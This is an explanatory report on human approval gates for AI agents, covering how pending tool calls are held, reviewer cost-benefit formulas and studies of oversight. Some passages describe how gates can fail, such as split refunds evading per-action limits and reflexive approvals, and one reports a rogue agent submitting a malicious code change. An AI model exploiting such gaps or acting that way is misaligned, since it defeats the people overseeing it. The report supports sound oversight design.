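# Human review gates for AI agents: benefits and costs

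## What a review gate is and how it works

A human review gate is a point in an AI agent's work where a proposed action waits until a person approves, edits or refuses it. Companies put gates in front of actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers, sometimes because regulation requires it. A gate can stop a mistake before it does any harm, and the person who made the decision can explain it afterwards. However, the company has to pay reviewers, the work takes longer, another person sees customers' data, and reviewers make mistakes too.

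The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values (the "arguments") that the tool needs. Ordinary software around the model reads the call and runs the tool. The gate is in that software, between the call and the tool, so it can hold an action whether or not the model asks for permission.

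Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and writes a call to a refund tool with the order number, an amount of $200 and a reason. Without a review gate, the tool sends the refund moments later.

### One refund, step by step

Before a tool runs, the software checks the agent's call against a policy. *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the manual for the popular agent-building toolkit LangChain, explains that developers list the tools that need a human decision. They can also add rules about a call's arguments so that, for instance, refunds under $50 go through automatically and larger ones wait for a decision.

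If the call has to wait, the software records it instead of running it and saves the state of the run so that work can resume from the same place. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the same sequence. Nothing needs to keep running during the wait, which can last for months in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*. The reviewer sees the pending request, with the exact tool name and arguments. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, the request also includes the agent's rationale.

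Four things can happen next.

- The reviewer approves. The tool runs with the agent's own arguments, and the result goes back to the model.
- The reviewer edits, changing $200 to $120, say. The tool runs with the new amount. By default LangChain puts a note in front of the result, telling the model that a person replaced the call and that it should not issue the original again. The conversation would otherwise show only the $200 call. LangChain also advises keeping edits small, because a large change can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once. With refunds, that means paying twice.
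- The reviewer refuses. The tool does not run, and the model receives an error with the reviewer's reason, for example that the courier has proof of delivery. If the reviewer gives no reason, a default message tells the model not to retry the call unless the user asks.
- Nobody answers. Sample code from Cloudflare sends a reminder after four hours and turns to a manager after 24. Whoever builds the gate has to decide what silence means in the end. For cybersecurity work OpenAI advises failing closed, so that no answer counts as a refusal. A retailer might prefer to pass the case to a second person, since a refusal by default leaves an honest customer without the money.

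After the reviewer decides, the software loads the saved state and continues the same run. Some agents write whole programs that make many tool calls. For these, Cloudflare restarts the program from the beginning, replays the finished calls from a log, and then runs the approved call for the first time.

A gate can fail even when the reviewer is careful. LangChain's software applies the developer's rule again when the run resumes. If the rule no longer requires review, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's decision, even a refusal. For example, if a rule holds refunds only outside office hours, a refund requested at night and refused after the office opens the next morning would still go through. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers, describes an "always approve" option that covers the same tool for the rest of the run, so a reviewer who uses it on a harmless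 refund also approves any later refunds in that run. If the company updates its agent while a request is waiting, the saved state may no longer work with the new code, so OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state.

An agent pauses for a clarifying question much as it does for a review gate, but it is asking for information rather than permission, and the two need separate handling. In LangChain's software, a person's reply to a question reaches the model as a successful tool result. If a reviewer typed "no, don't refund this" as a reply to a question, the refund tool would not run, but the agent would continue as though the refund had succeeded.

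### Where else a person can step in

The narrowest form of gate requires approval for single actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, in which the developer marks each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks a person before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a second language model looks at the particular click and decides whether to ask. The reviewer is the agent's own user, who knows what the task was for. At the retailer, the reviewer would be an employee, because the customer talking to the agent has an interest in approving the refund.

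A person can also approve a plan before any work starts. Magentic-UI shows the user a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent begins. If the agent later needs a new plan, the user must approve that too. This clears up misunderstandings while they are still easy to correct, but it leaves the details open. For example, a user who accepts the step "refund customers whose parcels went missing" has not seen how much each customer will receive.

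According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. People may read plans more carefully, but reasonable people also differ over plans, whereas most single requests are probably for routine and safe commands.

Review of finished output happens at the end of the job, and the reviewer is usually a specialist or the person who will use the result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates software incidents but cannot change the running system. It writes reports, and engineers decide what to do about them. Reviewing the output works well when only the output can do harm. If the agent's actions along the way can also do harm, the output may not show it. For example,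 reading a file may expose a password and leave no trace in the finished code.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% said so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These answers are self-reported, and actual habits may be worse.

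Under escalation, the agent works alone until a warning sign appears. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that have a second model score its confidence in each of the agent's responses. Experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

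Interruption is the loosest arrangement. The user watches the agent work and stops it when something looks wrong, and 57% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they do this. It is not strictly a gate, because the agent doesn't wait for approval. It suits work that a person can undo, like edits to a draft. It doesn't suit a refund that takes one second to issue, because the user can't stop it in time.

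### How common human involvement is

In the largest count, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

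Claude made these classifications by reading each call in its context. Anthropic's researchers checked a portion by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. The figure also covers much more than review gates, since a person can be in the loop without approving anything. Because the sample consists of calls rather than agents, long coding jobs with hundreds of small steps weigh heavily in it, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

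Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The same study followed users of Claude Code as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had passed 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the shift may only be people finding the setting that turns it off.

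*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an outside dataset of coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, supports some of this. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. But the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had reported that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt. Users pushed back on what the agent had done much more often, after roughly 46% of prompts, so most of the supervision in these logs was review of finished work.

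Outside coding, the best evidence is a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues of people building agents in finance, health care, retail and other fields. Of 60 agents in live or pilot use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. The builders kept runs short to keep the agents reliable. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own events and networks, so the percentages are rough. Short runs also don't guarantee that the gate is in the right place, since the retailer's agent needs only three steps to pay out a refund.

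Practice has changed since these figures were gathered. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. For many users, a classifier now approves routine actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

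### The numbers that describe a gate

Whether the retailer should want a gate depends on a handful of quantities. All of the following are invented.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Refund proposals in an eight-hour day | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals among them | 30 (3%) |
| Loss from each wrong refund that goes out | $200 |
| Time and cost of one review | 3 minutes, $2 |
| Proposals that a risk score can pick out | 200 |
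| Wrong proposals among those 200 | 21 |

With no gate, the retailer loses $6,000 a day. Reviewing every proposal takes 50 hours of work a day and costs $2,000. Reviewing only the 200 proposals that the risk score flags takes ten hours and costs $400. Of those 200, 10.5% are wrong, compared with about 1.1% of the other 800, so nine wrong refunds a day still go out without review.

Three rates describe what the reviewers do with the proposals that reach them. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that they stop or correct. The wrong-rejection rate is the share of correct proposals that they refuse. The approval rate is the share of all reviewed proposals that they approve. The catch rate covers only proposals that reach the reviewers, so reviewers with a 100% catch rate on the 200 selected proposals would stop only 21 of the day's 30 errors.

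The approval rate is the easiest to measure, because the software logs every decision, and it is the least informative. Write *w* for the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate and *r* for the wrong-rejection rate. If reviewers never edit a correct proposal, then

approval rate = *w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose one reviewer judges all 1,000 refunds correctly, rejecting the 30 wrong ones and approving the rest. The catch rate is 100%, the wrong-rejection rate is zero, and the approval rate is 97%. A second reviewer who rejects 30 refunds at random and approves the rest unread also has an approval rate of 97%, but on average stops only about one wrong refund and turns away about 29 good ones, for a catch rate of 3%.

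Claude Code's users also approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which is one form of approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles many requests. The company has other evidence for this view, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because a flawless reviewer would approve the same share if 3% of requests deserved refusal. Distinguishing reflexive approval from careful review requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

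## Estimating how much accuracy a reviewer adds

A review prevents a loss only when the agent's proposal is wrong and the reviewer notices. Every review costs money, and it does harm when the reviewer rejects a correct proposal.

As before, *w* is the chance that a proposal is wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the wrong-rejection rate. Let *L* be the loss that the company avoids by stopping a wrong proposal, *K* the cost of refusing a correct one, and *m* the cost of the review itself. Then

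net benefit of one review = *wcL* − (1 − *w*)*rK* − *m*.

### The refund example

Without a gate, the retailer loses $6,000 a day to 30 wrong refunds of $200 each. Reviewing all 1,000 proposals costs $2,000 a day. If we assume for now that reviewers never refuse a good refund, the gate gains $6,000 × *c* − $2,000 a day, where *c* is the catch rate. It breaks even when reviewers catch one third of the wrong refunds, or ten of the 30.

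But reviewers also refuse some correct refunds. Suppose they refuse 5% of the 970 correct ones, and each refusal costs $10 in support calls and apologies. That adds $485 a day to the cost of review and raises the break-even catch rate to about 41%.

| Catch rate | Daily result, no wrong rejections | Daily result, 5% wrong rejections at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | −$1,184 | −$1,669 |
| 33.3% | $0 | −$485 |
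| 41.4% | $485 | $0 |
| 80% | $2,800 | $2,315 |
| 100% | $4,000 | $3,515 |

The 13.6% row is there because it is a measured catch rate, from a study discussed under "Keeping reviewers attentive".

In general, the break-even catch rate is

*c* = (*m* + (1 − *w*)*rK*) / *wL*.

Each quantity in the break-even calculation is easy to get wrong. If the retailer loses $50 of future profit for each customer it wrongly refuses, wrong rejections cost $2,425 a day instead of $485, and the gate needs a catch rate of 74% to break even. *L* is the loss that the review avoids, which may be less than the refund. If the retailer could recover half of its wrong refunds later anyway, *L* would fall to $100 and the original break-even catch rate would double to two thirds.

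Whether review saves money also depends on the agent's error rate. With an 80% catch rate and the $10 refusals, reviewing everything breaks even when about 1.6% of proposals are wrong. If a new model cut the error rate from 3% to 1.5%, equally accurate review would go from gaining $2,315 a day to losing about $90.

### When a gate lowers accuracy

At an 80% catch rate and a 5% wrong-rejection rate, the retailer's reviewers correct 24 mistakes a day and make about 48 new ones. The share of refunds decided correctly falls from 97% to about 94.6%. The review gate still saves the retailer money because one wrong refund costs as much as 20 wrong refusals, but a company that measured only accuracy would remove it.

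There is a simpler test for accuracy alone. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. The other cases don't affect the comparison because review leaves them unchanged.

In one study, a model used weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River was warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. The model was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. A selection rule then sent 44% of those days to a simulated reviewer. Overall accuracy fell to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time. To improve overall accuracy, the reviewer had to be right more than 93.05% of the time, which was the model's own accuracy on the days sent for review.

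The model did no worse on the days sent for review than on the rest because the rule considered how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it was. The rule set a penalty of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, so it sent many days for review on which the model was probably right but a mistake would carry a large penalty. Many real gates work the same way. For example, a company reviews large payments because of their size, though its agent may handle them as well as it handles small ones. In such cases, a reviewer has to be very accurate to avoid adding errors.

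The costs behaved as the formula suggests. With a perfect reviewer and a charge of only 5 for a missed warm day, review cost slightly more than letting the model act alone. With a charge of 100, review cost 78% less. Yu and colleagues also tried an automatic rule that accounted for the unequal costs when deciding whether to call a day warm. It cost 0.596 a day without a reviewer, compared with 0.567 with a perfect reviewer and the same rule for selecting days. A simpler way of selecting days lowered the cost with review to 0.416, so people could still add something. But a fair test compares a gate with the best automatic alternative. The retailer might get much of the benefit of review by having its agent check the courier's delivery record before it proposes a refund.

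The simulated reviewer made mistakes at random, as often on easy days as on hard ones, but real people probably make more mistakes on hard cases. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary refunds is therefore a poor estimate of the value used in the formula, which is their accuracy on the refunds that the gate sends them.

### What experiments with people and AI have found

Well before agents became common, researchers were asking whether people improve on AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does at a gate. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which puts experiments with different measures on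 the same scale.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, combining people with an AI gave lower accuracy than the AI alone on one task and higher accuracy on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. That would explain how the two together can do better than either alone, which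 simple averaging could not achieve. If so, when a company deploys an agent because it outperforms the staff, those staff may also be poor at catching its mistakes when they review its work.

Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that participants rarely had a chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback in any condition.

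Human-AI combinations with feedback scored 0.12 relative to the better of the person and the AI, and those without it scored −0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies where the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, a refund reviewer who learns which approvals turned out to be fraudulent could plausibly get better at the job. Most people in these experiments received no feedback, much like a reviewer who never learns the outcomes.

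The problem has persisted as AI has improved. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could be used for the second comparison. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so individual entries may be wrong.

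Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a use for reviewers that the formula omits. A reviewer can add evidence, for example by phoning the courier, whereas rereading the same order page mostly provides a second opinion, which may be worse than the AI's.

### A field experiment at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, and their 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. From August 15, 302 of the workers supervised an agent that handled standard requests, which made up about 6% of all chats. The other 345 continued without it.

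This setup used escalation rather than approval of each action. The agent talked to the customer and followed the company's standard procedures. Its human supervisor could take over the chat at any time, and monitoring software also handed it over when a request went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. The supervisor then finished the chat.

Alibaba assigned workers to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups measure the effect of the whole arrangement. With the agent, standard requests took 16.8% less time, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days did not clearly change, although it rose by 2.5 percentage points in an hour-by-hour version of the analysis. On the remaining chats, which people handled in both groups, ratings rose by 0.091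 points. Workers with the agent switched away from those chats less often, so they may have had more attention to give them. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster with no clear change in quality.

No group used the agent without supervisors, so the experiment compares a supervised agent with people working alone. Its results can't show how much the supervisors added, which the formula requires.

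To find out where takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how a person had become involved. In this non-randomised part of the study, they paired each one with a chat that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The paired chats had similar opening messages, problems, customers and workers.

| How a person became involved | Agent's chats | Duration | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
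|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the request beyond the agent | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | 40.8% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| The worker chose to step in | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

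The percentages for duration are the paper's, and they are differences in logarithms. As exact percentage changes, 19.1% becomes about 21%, 40.8% becomes about 50%, and the 64.6% saving becomes about 48%.

When the agent couldn't do what the customer needed, human takeover preserved quality but made the chat longer. Takeover did much worse once the customer was frustrated. Workers who took over those chats also put in less effort. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure, and were less active in looking for information and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as hopeless. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier, and ratings fell by less.

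The evidence for early takeover is only suggestive. The groups depend on what happened during the chat, but the matching uses what was known at its start. A customer who ended up angry may have had a harder problem than the first message revealed, and many of the customers in the paired chats never got angry. Some of the 0.928-point drop probably happened before the worker arrived. Workers may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save. Ratings fell by 0.858 points even when nobody took over, although those customers were no more likely to come back, so many people may have disliked talking to the agent.

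If the timing effect is real, *L* shrinks the longer the reviewer waits, because more of the damage has already happened. A gate in front of the refund tool can still save the $200 because the money has not left yet, but it does little for a customer who has already spent ten messages arguing with the agent.

### Why unusual cases often favour people

The Alibaba paper includes a chat in which a customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The agent checked the refund order, saw that it had gone through and said there was no problem. The worker who took over solved the problem by finding something the agent had missed, a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request, and refunding that as well.

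Missing context of this kind seems to be common. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team built an AI model with the help of agents. Team members recalled what allowed work to continue on 588 tasks that ran into difficulty. It was human help in 76.0% of them, and the agent recovered alone in 23.0%. The most frequent kinds of help were adding context or clarifying the requirements (35.2%) and diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). People took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. These figures rely on the team's memories of its own project, and they don't show how many agents would have recovered if left alone for longer.

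People also know what they want, including things they never told the agent. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of agents on professional desktop software, included tasks with incomplete instructions where the agent could ask the user for the rest. The two models in its analysis of collaboration did worse on these than on any other kind of interactive task. They rarely asked and mostly committed to their first guess. A review gate gives the user a chance to correct that guess.

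People can know what they want and still miss an agent's mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and the person and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. While the agent was working, some participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result, which no automatic check could have anticipated.

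This advantage mostly disappears at the retailer, because the reviewer is an employee who knows no more than the agent about whether the customer would prefer a replacement. The employee may know other things, such as that a warehouse flooded last week.

Under the assumptions in *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), human judgment is most valuable where people's assessments vary from case to case in ways that the AI's do not track, and where that variation affects the outcome. The size of the disagreement matters less than this variation. If the retailer's agent always proposed refunds that were 10% too high, people would disagree with every one, but a line of code could fix the error. In the paper's test on scientific peer review, human input on three of ten aspects of a submission did nearly as well as input on all ten.

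The most familiar argument for keeping a person involved is that a model may face new situations. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other measuring stations without retraining it, it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. The reviewer who was right 90% of the time had lowered accuracy on the original river, but would have raised it at all ten of these stations if they stayed that accurate on unfamiliar rivers.

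That condition can fail. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study in which people worked with an AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data. Together they did no better than the AI alone. The situation can also be new to the reviewer. Someone who has never seen a certain kind of refund fraud has no particular advantage over the agent, and has little time to acquire one at three minutes per case.

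Reviewers sometimes receive outside information in time to act on it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a human maintainer refused a malicious code change from an AI agent in July 2026 after a student warned the maintainer about it.

### Trials in which people improved an agent's work

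The clearest recent gains come from people who told an agent what was wrong and let it try again. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, mostly simple and well defined. Experienced freelancers graded each result against a list of requirements. When a job failed, the agent could try again using their comments.

| Agent's model | Jobs completed at first attempt | After one round of feedback |
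|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

A second attempt without any comments might have produced some of this improvement, but the researchers did not test that. The freelancers had the list of requirements, and their grades determined which jobs counted as failures, so the trial did not measure how many errors a reviewer would notice unaided. Upwork's staff ran the study, and the company earns its money from freelancers. The models are well over a year old, and current ones would leave fewer failures to fix.

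Even with a correct diagnosis, the agents rescued only 18% to 23% of the failed jobs they retried. This hardly matters for a refund, because the retailer saves most of the money just by stopping the wrong payment. It matters more for a report or a piece of software, because stopping a bad version still leaves the customer with nothing.

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) also found better results with human involvement. On office tasks that draw on many files, 20 experts who could use agents as tools beat fully autonomous agents at every level of difficulty. But these experts did the work themselves with an agent's help, which is a much bigger and more expensive role than approving an agent's proposals.

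Yi and colleagues offer a way to judge whether such gains are worth the cost. Dividing the extra cost per job by the increase in the chance of success gives the job value above which human help pays for itself. Their agents' success rates rose by 11.5 to 14 percentage points. If all of that gain came from the feedback, and the feedback added an average of $10 to the cost of each job, it would pay for itself only on jobs worth more than about $71 to $87.

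## Choosing which actions to send for review

The net-benefit formula also works for a single proposal if someone can estimate how likely that proposal is to be wrong. A company can then send the risky proposals to its reviewers and let the agent carry out the rest.

An action goes to a human reviewer when a fixed rule requires it (such as a limit on payments), when a score estimates a high risk of a mistake, or when the agent requests review. Each trigger misses different mistakes.

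### The escalation threshold

Suppose a proposal has a chance *p* of being correct. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. A perfect reviewer removes that loss at a cost of *m*, so review is worthwhile when *m* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* < 1 − *m*/*L*.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only cutoff that minimises expected cost, provided the estimates of *p* are accurate. With a perfect reviewer, the retailer's cutoff is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99, so every refund with more than a 1% chance of being wrong should go to review.

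A real reviewer removes only a share *c* of the expected loss, where *c* is the catch rate. The condition becomes

*p* < 1 − *m*/(*cL*).

The retailer's threshold is 0.9875 if reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, and about 0.93 if they catch 13.6%. A company with weak reviewers should send them fewer cases, because each $2 review is less likely to catch a mistake. Wrong rejections also lower the threshold slightly, from 0.9875 to about 0.984 if reviewers who catch 80% of mistakes also refuse 5% of good refunds and each wrong refusal costs $10.

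### Reviewing 200 refunds or all 1,000

As before, the retailer's risk score flags 200 refunds a day, 21 of them wrong, and misses nine wrong refunds among the other 800. The daily gains below don't count wrong rejections.

| Catch rate | Review if *p* is below | Gain from reviewing the riskiest 200 | Gain from reviewing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.926 | $171 | −$1,184 |
| 80% | 0.9875 | $2,960 | $2,800 |
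| 100% | 0.99 | $3,800 | $4,000 |

Of the flagged refunds, 89.5% are correct, which is below all three thresholds, so reviewing them is worthwhile even when reviewers miss most errors. About 98.9% of the other 800 are correct, so reviewing those is worthwhile only if reviewers are nearly perfect.

At an 80% catch rate, selective review saves the retailer $160 a day more than full review, but it lets 13.2 wrong refunds through instead of 6. Reviewing the other 800 costs $1,600 and stops 7.2 errors, which is about $222 per error, more than the $200 each error costs the retailer.

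Full review can still be the right choice. If a wrong refund costs more than $222, perhaps because people who receive one try again, the extra reviews pay for themselves. A contract or a regulator might also limit the number of errors. If the limit were ten wrong refunds a day, the retailer would have to review more than the riskiest 200, even at a loss.

Full review also doesn't depend on the risk score. If fraudsters learned which signals the score uses and it became no better than chance, the 200 flagged refunds would contain only six errors. Selective review would then gain $560 a day, and about 25 wrong refunds would go out. But the comparison assumes the same catch rate for both workloads, and reviewers may look less closely when they have five times as many cases (see "Keeping reviewers attentive").

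### Fixed rules

A fixed rule, such as a list of tools that need approval, doesn't rely on the agent's judgment. For agents that write code, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that scans for calls to sensitive tools, such as database updates, before the code runs.

Deciding what the rules should cover is harder. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of when agents should stop for a person, gives models a list of conditions that justify asking, including when an action is destructive, costly or hard to reverse, affects something outside the agent's workspace, or involves sensitive data. Under its instructions, committing to an action is not enough reason by itself to ask.

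Rules like these identify actions that could do a lot of damage, but they often don't distinguish mistakes from correct actions. If most of the retailer's refunds are around $200, a payment limit will hold nearly all of them or nearly none.

A rule that checks one action at a time can also miss the combined effect of several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. For example, if the retailer reviews only refunds above $50, its agent could pay out $200 on one order in five refunds of $40. A limit on the total per order would prevent this, but the retailer would have to anticipate the problem to set one.

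A sensible rule can do harm if it blocks actions outright. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that searches for steps to undo an action and blocks the action if it can't find a good enough sequence. With one small model, this raised the average score on airline customer service tasks from 0.351 to 0.462, but lowered it on retail tasks from 0.213 to 0.113. One likely reason is that it also blocked legitimate actions that nobody could undo. Another version asks the user to confirm instead, but it has no comparable results. It also allows the action if it finds a word of consent in the user's recent messages, so it could mistake a "yes" to another question for approval.

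A rule can also look better than it is. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which an agent must act, ask permission, ask for information or refuse. Pochampally's crude rule, which looks for risky words and phrases about missing information, agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did.

But the rule gave different decisions in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could restore a deleted file. The models responded as intended in 22 to 34 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule to show that agreement alone is a poor test, and had already seen the scenarios, so the rule would probably do worse on new ones.

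### Risk and confidence scores

A score can distinguish between two refunds of the same size. It might come from a separate model trained on past refunds or from the agent's stated confidence.

The threshold formula works only if the score is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 99 in 100 of the refunds the agent rates at 99% are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias moves the effective threshold by the size of the bias. If the retailer's agent overstated its chances by five points, a threshold of 0.99 would send for review only refunds with less than a 94% chance of being right. The retailer would then accept expected losses of up to $12 to save a $2 review.

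Real agents can greatly overestimate how often they succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that Google's Gemini, after finishing its tasks, estimated that it had succeeded on 77% of them when it had succeeded on 22%. Agents asked to look for bugs in the work tended to give better estimates but were still overconfident. Giving agents more information doesn't necessarily help, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search make them more overconfident.

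Training can improve calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent trained to predict whether it would succeed at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A refund agent with the same weakness might predict that claims about missing parcels often go wrong but be unable to pick out which of today's claims will.

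Cases where the agent is confident and wrong do the most harm, and a confidence cutoff doesn't send them for review. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) identifies these cases as the main weakness of agents that hand difficult work to a stronger model.

A company can avoid some of these problems by choosing its cutoff from past cases with known outcomes. It can see how many errors each cutoff would have caught. The score then only has to rank risky cases above safe ones, and the ranking would be the same if the agent always overstated its confidence by 20 points.

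### How much review a good score saves

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this ranking affects the amount of human work needed. Their method, READY, searches for the review policy that requires the least human work to reach a given level of accuracy. They tested it with 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. A typical question was whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

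Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence percentage, and verdicts with confidence below a cutoff counted as going to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if it did well enough that luck was an unlikely explanation.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But reaching 76% accuracy required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In pairs of one correct and one wrong verdict, its confidence was higher for the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

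The exact percentages depend partly on chance. Agents tend to give the same few confidence values, so a small change in the cutoff can send many more cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and only reviewing every case met the researchers' requirements. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was a more reliable guide to whether it was right. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable cutoff went well past the target.

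No clinicians took part, so the results also depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right verdict. They repeated the calculation with other percentages.

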